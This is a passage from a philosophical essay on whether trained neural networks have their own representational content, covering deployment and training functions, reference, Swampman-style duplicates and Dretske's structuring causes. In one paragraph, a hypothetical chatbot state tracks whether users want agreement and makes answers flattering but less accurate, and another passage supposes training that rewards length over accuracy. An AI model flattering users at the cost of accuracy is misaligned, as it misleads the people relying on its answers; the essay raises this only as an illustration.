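| Thatched, not poor | 20 | Yes | Correct | Wrong |
| Brown plastic roof, poor | 10 | Yes | Wrong | Correct |
| Metal roof, poor | 50 | No | Correct | Wrong |
| Metal roof, not poor | 740 | No | Correct | Correct |

The unit is about thatched roofs and makes 10 mistakes if we judge it by its training, but it is about poor households and makes 70 mistakes if we judge it by its present use. The two standards give different results for 80 houses, although the network and its photographs are the same.

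The main argument for the second standard is that it fits what engineers want to explain. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* points out that researchers who study the inside of networks usually want to predict and prevent failures in the tasks people now use the networks for. The charity, for example, needs to know about the 70 mistakes even if the network was right about the thatch. These researchers' methods also make little use of a network's history. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends describing a component by what activates it, what happens after it activates, or preferably both, and neither kind of description requires a training history.

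However, the charity also needs to know why the network picked 20 households that aren't poor. It picked them because it detects thatch. The definition of component functions seems to allow for this explanation. An earlier unit that responds to the texture of straw helps find poor households by detecting straw, just as the minerals help concrete last by forming plates. This unit could then represent the same thing whether its function comes from present use or from training, and only what the output represents would differ.

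Deployment functions have more trouble with states that work against the users. Suppose people deploy a chatbot to give accurate answers, but one of its states tracks whether a user wants agreement and makes the answers more flattering and less accurate. The state doesn't contribute to accuracy, so it has no deployment function and, on this proposal, no content. Yet engineers who wanted to stop the flattery would need to describe what the state tracks. A theory based on selection could account for the state's content if training kept the state because it tracked what users wanted to hear and raters rewarded agreement.

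Conflicting uses also pose a difficulty. If the fire service and the charity used the same network on the same day, its output for a thatched house whose owners weren't poor would be correct for one and wrong for the other. That is acceptable for a tool, but it suggests that the content belongs to each use and not to the state itself.

A selection theorist can take the new job into account. By Dennett's reasoning about Panama, the charity's choice of the network could itself count as selection. If the charity chose the network for its ability to find poor households, the output would be about them from the first day. On a stricter theory, the output would gain this content only after the network had had some successes and the charity had kept it because of them. In either case, the theorist would also need to explain what happens to the old content, since the unit is still there because it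 once found thatch.

If deployment functions determine a network's content, the original objection is correct, because the content depends on people assigning a use and is therefore derived by definition. Derived content may be all engineers need when they talk about representations. But the case for deployment functions rests on their usefulness to engineers, which doesn't rule out the network's states having other content that comes from training.

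### Names and the designers' intentions

The philosopher Samuel Wheeler accepts that a language model borrows its purposes, and uses this to explain how its words refer. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, he describes a father and son, both called Samuel, who share an email account. Their bank sends messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Each message refers to only one of them, though nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The father meant himself when he filled in a form, and the bank's computer then sent the messages automatically. Wheeler attributes the reference to an intention that the bank and its customers share.

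Wheeler doesn't think ChatGPT joins the chains of use that Koch describes. He says that training uses people's posts only as evidence about sequences of words, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without caring what the books say. He thinks ChatGPT's outputs can instead be true or false because its designers built it to give true and relevant answers. Wheeler compares it to a thermostat that displays 70.3 °F. The thermostat has no intentions, but it displays a truth if it works as its designers intended.

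The designers' general aim could explain why a false answer counts as a failure, but not why "Peano" refers to Peano, since the designers may never have thought about him. A sensor connects the thermostat to the room, and the bank's message goes back to a form that one particular Samuel filled in. Wheeler suggests that ChatGPT treats names somewhat like detailed descriptions, and uses context to distinguish Tom Jones the singer from the novel *Tom Jones*. But descriptions can fit the wrong person, as Luke's description of Peano did.

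Wheeler also accepts that a model's outputs have meaning only because people meant something by the training text. He therefore disagrees with Koch less than it seems, especially since Koch relies on what developers build models to do. A name's history seems necessary to explain whom it refers to, even if the developers' aims explain why the model ought to use it truthfully.

### How content arises and whether a state has it

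Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model depends on people for its connection to the world, but deny that this makes its content a matter of interpretation. How a state came to have content is a separate question from whether it has any. They distinguish basic representations, such as the states in the visual system that detect edges, from those that get their content partly from other states with content. A person's sentences belong to the second group because they depend on the person's beliefs and intentions, but they don't need a listener to give them meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière put a model's states about uranium in the same group. They add that users could misinterpret a model's output by taking it to mean something other than what the model represented, which would be impossible if the users' interpretation supplied all the meaning.

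This reply concerns the people who wrote the training text. The people who choose the rewards are a harder case, because rewarding a model for doing something looks like assigning it a use. The argument from post-training, where judges reward accurate answers, depends on those choices.

But a reward affects a network only by changing its weights, and the result can differ from what the developers wanted. Suppose developers want accurate answers, but a mistake in their scoring program rewards long ones. Training will favour states that make answers longer. On a selection theory, the function of those states is to lengthen answers, even though the developers wanted accuracy. The drinks machine is different, because its accepting state is about balboas as soon as its owners choose it to detect them. Trainers influence which functions a network's states acquire, but they can't give a state a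 function just by wanting it to have one.

Animal breeding supports the same conclusion. For centuries, shepherds chose which dogs to breed, with definite purposes in mind, so a sheepdog's abilities depend partly on human choices, as a network's do. Yet few people would conclude that when the dog sees a sheep, its visual state is about the sheep only because shepherds wanted help with their flocks. The dog, unlike a network, also had wild ancestors whose visual systems evolved without human selection. But if human selection always made functions borrowed, any ability that breeding added to the dog would have only derived content, which is hard to believe.

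A model's content is still derived under Speaks's strict definition, but so is much of what people learn from one another. Under the looser definition, content is derived if it needs someone to interpret the state or assign it a use. If the charity closed and the fire service stopped using the network, the network's output would no longer have a deployment function, but training would still have selected that output for tracking thatch.

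## Whether identical systems with different histories could differ in content

If a state's content depends on how training selected it, two networks could match in every weight and still have states about different things. Donald Davidson posed the human version of this problem in 1987. He imagined that lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby, destroying him and, by coincidence, turning the tree into his exact physical replica. This Swampman goes home, appears to recognise Davidson's friends, and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell him from Davidson.

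Davidson concluded that Swampman means nothing by the sounds it makes and has no thoughts. It can't recognise a friend, because it has never met anyone. Theories that appeal to history lead to the same conclusion for different reasons. On the causal-historical account, Swampman's use of "Peano" doesn't refer to anyone, because nobody passed the name on to it. In teleosemantics, its brain states lack content because they have no selected functions. On Dretske's early theory, Swampman never had a learning period in which its states could acquire content.

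Many people find it hard to believe that a replica with no history, such as Swampman, would think about nothing at all, and *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) calls this "an arguably bad result" for theories based on selection. Twin Earth had already suggested that replicas can think about different liquids, but each replica in that case still thinks about something. Some of the resistance comes from considerations about consciousness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. If Swampman has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to Swampman that something is red, and that experience is already about something. A machine version avoids this complication for anyone who thinks the machine has no sensations.

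### Three ways to get the same weights

Before training, developers set a network's weights to random numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine that these numbers happen to equal the weights of a trained language model, and they call the result Swamp LLM. For a model with 100 billion 16-bit weights, if every value were equally likely, the chance would be one in a number about 480 billion digits long.

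Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the random network's states are about nothing. When the network is created, its states have no causal links to the world, and no history determines which of its outputs are successes. The lack of a standard for success is the more lasting problem. The states would soon gain causal links, because once a user types that it is raining, some activation in the network depends on the rain through the user's message.

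In Coelho Mollo and Millière's other case, Lucky Pre-Training, a network trained only to predict text ends up by coincidence with exactly the same weights as a model that also went through post-training. They think this network has whatever content pre-training can provide, but lacks any content that the other model got from post-training.

This has the odd consequence that the same state can be correct in one network and incorrect in the other, even when both produce the same true sentence. Suppose most writers say that bats are blind, but judges rewarded the post-trained model for denying it, and one of its states now has the function of tracking whether bats are blind. Suppose the same state in the lucky network has only the function of tracking what people usually write. If both networks go into this state and answer that bats can see, the state is correct in the post-trained model but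 incorrect in the lucky one, because most writers say the opposite.

Copying a file is a much more common way to get the same weights. Companies train a model once, then run it on thousands of processors, most of which took no part in the training. If only the hardware that went through training could have states with content, nearly every chatbot people use would, like the random network, have none.

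But a copy depends on the original, and the random network doesn't. If training had given a weight the value 0.3 instead of 0.2, the copy would also contain 0.3, while the random network would be unaffected. Teleosemantics already relies on this kind of dependence, since hearts and hammers get their functions through copying. Copying is also hard to separate from continuing to exist. In *On Swampkinds*, Millikan (1996) describes a person tomorrow as a sort of copy of the same person today. Large training runs usually spread the work over many processors that exchange weights, so no single piece of hardware may have done all the learning.

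Copying can pass on a standard of correctness even when the copy is faulty. Suppose a storage error changes a few weights, so that a state that tracked rain in the original system responds to snow in the copy. On a selection theory, the copied state still has the function of tracking rain, just as a defective heart still has the function of pumping blood, so it misrepresents snow as rain.

The table compares each network with the fully trained original.

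| Theory | Copied file | Same weights from pre-training alone | Same weights by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational, using present connections only | Same content | Same content | Same content |
| Informational, with a learning period | Same content, if the original's learning counts | Content from pre-training | No content |
| Causal-historical | Names refer | Names refer | Names don't refer |
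| Teleosemantics | Same content, if copying passes on functions | Content from pre-training | No content at first |
| Internal organisation alone | Same content | Same content | Same content |
| Consciousness or the brain's powers | Same content, or none in either | Same content, or none in either | Same content, or none in either |

Fodor's asymmetric dependence theory belongs in the top row because it concerns which dependences hold now, not how they arose. The bottom row assumes that physically identical systems have the same experiences. Dretske denied this because he thought experience also depends on history.

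### Whether the intuition matters

Millikan and Karen Neander dismiss the intuition that Swampman could think by comparing it to the idea that there could be water without H₂O. That seemed possible before anyone knew any chemistry, but it wasn't, because water is H₂O. Similarly, if thoughts are historical things, as species are, a Swampman that thinks only appears to be possible. The comparison shows that the intuition could be wrong, but chemists had independent evidence about water, and philosophers have no theory of content that is nearly as secure.

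Millikan also argues that no science could cover both humans and Swampman. We can learn about people in general by studying a few of them, because their genes come from the same pool and selection has kept them alike. Swampman resembles Davidson only in its inner structure. One could imagine a series of swamp creatures, each slightly different from the last, leading from Swampman to an elephant and eventually to the Eiffel Tower. Nothing in the series determines where psychology should stop applying. Millikan concludes that the kinds that psychologists study, such as belief and desire, include only states with the right ancestry.

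Shea objects that Millikan's argument doesn't explain why content should depend on ancestry. Humans are also physical objects, and the physics of a person falling off a cliff applies equally to Swampman. The objection is stronger for identical networks, because anyone who has recorded the trained model's probabilities for a prompt can predict the random network's exactly, which is better than any prediction from one human to another. The two networks might still differ in content, but Millikan can't support that by saying that generalisations fail to carry over from one to the other.

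Papineau instead allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says that teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, which has no swamp creatures. This reply is less convincing for machines. A toy network with ten weights, each either 1 or −1, has only 1,024 possible settings, so an engineer who chose settings at random would match the trained network about once in 1,024 attempts. A theory of content for machines therefore can't ignore such a match on the ground that it never occurs, even though nobody is likely to have strong intuitions about so simple a network.

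### How quickly a history can begin

Shea accepts that a newly formed swamp system has no content, at least if it is simple, but he thinks it soon acquires some. He imagines that an earthquake in an engineer's workshop assembles a copy of his machine that runs along a line. Suppose it always stops at 10 metres, until a random event changes its target to 7. Nothing yet determines whether the machine is failing to reach 10 or succeeding in reaching 7. But if there is a power source at 10 metres and the machine has recharged there a few times, stopping at 7 is a failure, because its earlier visits to 10 metres help to explain why it is still running.

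Shea's view is therefore easier to accept than one that requires evolution, because the latter implies that Swampman would have no thoughts even after a long life of learning. Shea also leaves open whether a swamp human's conscious states and thoughts have content from the start.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* recommends Shea's reply as a way to apply theories of function to AI. The reply works best for systems that keep learning. A random network with fixed weights could answer questions for years without learning anything, whereas Swampman would begin to learn almost immediately. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that even brief fine-tuning would start to give the network's states functions.

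Fine-tuning might hardly change the random network, since its weights are already those that training would have produced, but it can still preserve them, much as natural selection preserves a trait by removing harmful mutations. In the earlier example of rain and "umbrella", the upward and downward changes to the connection balance out. If the connection became stronger, further training would weaken it again. The connection's past effects would then explain why it still had that strength, though not how it first got it. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* proposes a similar compromise, on which a structure has content only if there is a reason for its "continued presence" that gives it a function.

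Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, suggests that Swampman's own brain could supply the history, because it adjusts its thoughts to fit its surroundings as Swampman looks around and considers its situation. Demski contrasts this with atoms of gas that happen to spell "1+1=2" and immediately drift apart. A language model with fixed weights falls between the two, because its activations adjust to a conversation but nothing preserves the adjustment after the conversation ends.

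Demski also considers dropping the requirement of a history. We could call something optimised if we can predict its features well by assuming that it serves a purpose. Swampman's thoughts would then have content immediately, but so would the message in the gas. Demski treats this as a choice between two useful definitions. One commenter, James Diacoumis, tries to exclude the gas by requiring one mechanism that produces a state and another that uses it, both of which Swampman has and the gas lacks. The random network would also qualify, but Diacoumis admits that, without a history, it may be unclear which of several possible uses determines the content.

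### Functions without a past

Accounts that base function on what a system can do now would give the random network content at once. Shea's main argument against the simplest of these accounts uses two swamp systems. Catcher reliably catches moving objects. Misser just as reliably reaches slightly to one side, so objects glance off its hand. If whatever a system reliably does counts as success, both are always successful. If a random change then made Catcher behave like Misser, we would naturally say it had started to make mistakes, but on this account it would only have acquired a new function.

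Bence Nanay avoids this result by defining a trait's function as what would contribute to the organism's fitness. Catching food would help Catcher and missing it wouldn't, whatever either system had done before. Gualtiero Piccinini's account is similar, but it bases functions on regular contributions to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. Neither account applies easily to a language model, which doesn't reproduce or need food. Users could supply the missing goals through deployment functions, but the content would then be derived.

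Millikan raises a further problem for attempts to determine what thoughts are about from present dispositions. Swampman's thought "my wife" could be about the woman it is disposed to recognise, but it might mistake her sister for her in the garden, and would fail to recognise her in a good enough disguise. To exclude such cases, we have to decide which possible situations count, including whether Swampman may wear glasses or use a telescope. Millikan argues that limiting these to normal conditions requires appealing to the thinker's history, because what is normal for a thinker depends on that history.

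Engineers face the same problem when they test a classifier. They could conclude that its unit responds only to dogs, or that it doesn't, depending on whether they include toy dogs, foxes at dusk, and images designed to fool it. For a trained network, the training photographs provide at least one principled way to decide which test conditions to include. The random network has no training photographs, so the engineers would have to choose the conditions themselves.

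### What content could explain if history determines it

A deeper objection, which doesn't depend on intuitions about Swampman, is that if only the trained model's states have content, that content seems to make no difference to what the model does. The random network gives the same probabilities for every prompt, and the same intervention has the same effect on both. Yet people normally explain behaviour by content, as when they say that a man takes an umbrella because he believes it is raining.

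Stephen Stich, who argued from a replica like Swampman before Davidson did, concluded that a science of behaviour should ignore any difference between a person and an exact replica. He thought this left little room for beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. Fodor's milder conclusion, which he called methodological solipsism, was that psychology should study mental states without referring to their relations to the outside world. *It Is What You Think* quotes Fred Dretske's comparison of a belief to a brick that breaks a window. The brick breaks the window because of its weight and speed, and the fact that it was made in Hoboken is irrelevant. The worry is that a belief's content might be just as irrelevant to what the belief causes.

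Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause comes before an effect and regularly leads to it. A structuring cause makes the triggering cause have that effect. For example, pressing a switch is the triggering cause of a lamp turning on, and the electrician's wiring of the room is the structuring cause. With different wiring, the same press might have started a fan.

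Dretske thinks explanations of behaviour usually look for structuring causes. In his view, raising an arm is the process in which some internal state causes the arm to move. A neuroscientist can explain what triggered the movement without mentioning content. But we can also ask why that state causes that movement, and the answer may be that learning connected them because of what the state carried information about.

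In a trained network, the "rain" activation makes "umbrella" more likely because of the present weights, which have their values because "umbrella" often followed descriptions of rain during training. In the random network, the same activation has the same effect, but only by coincidence. The two networks can therefore behave identically even though only the trained network's behavior has an explanation that involves content.

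Dretske's distinction is a good reply to the charge that historical content explains nothing, but it gives content a more limited role than people usually expect. Once the weights are in place, they are enough to produce the output, and the history explains only why they are there. The history may also be less specific than the content. Each change to the weights depended on particular words in particular texts, and someone could describe the same changes as a response to rain or to descriptions of rain. The distinction doesn't determine which of these contents a state has.

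### Learners, programs and trained networks

Dretske held that meaning can be a structuring cause in animals that learn but not in computers that people program. Suppose a programmer writes a rule that prints "take an umbrella" whenever a certain sensor is on, because they believe the sensor detects rain. If the sensor actually detected snow but the programmer still believed it detected rain, they would have written the same rule. What the sensor actually indicates therefore shapes the machine only if it influences the programmer's belief.

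An animal's learning depends more directly on what its states indicate. If a rat's internal state had instead occurred with a sound that never came before food, the rat wouldn't have learned to approach the food tray in that state.

Trained networks are closer to the rat. Nobody decided to connect the "rain" activation to "umbrella", and the developers probably didn't know it existed. If the activation had occurred with descriptions of snow instead, training would have given it a weaker connection to "umbrella". *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* stresses that mutations are random and weight changes are not, but this difference doesn't count against networks here. Dretske requires only that a connection form because of what the state indicates.

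But in a model trained only on text, the connection would have formed in the same way even if every description of rain had been fictional. On Dretske's account, the structuring cause is therefore more likely to be the state's relation to text than its relation to actual rain. A robot that learns from its own attempts to grasp a cup more plausibly has states whose relation to the world shaped its behaviour.

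Copies are hard to classify, because Dretske required an individual to learn for itself. If each processor that runs a copied model counts as a new individual, its connections are innate, like the behaviour of a newly hatched cuckoo. If the learner is the set of weights, the copy has already done the learning. The second view seems more reasonable, since the weights may have moved between processors throughout training.

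An activation can also have one effect that comes from training and another that comes from a program. Suppose engineers use a probe to find the "rain" activation in a finished model, then write a rule that sends farmers an alert whenever it passes a threshold. Training explains why the activation makes "umbrella" more likely, while the engineers' belief that it tracks rain explains why it triggers the alert. If they had misread the probe and the activation tracked snow, the farmers would still get an alert, but the model would be less likely to mention umbrellas.
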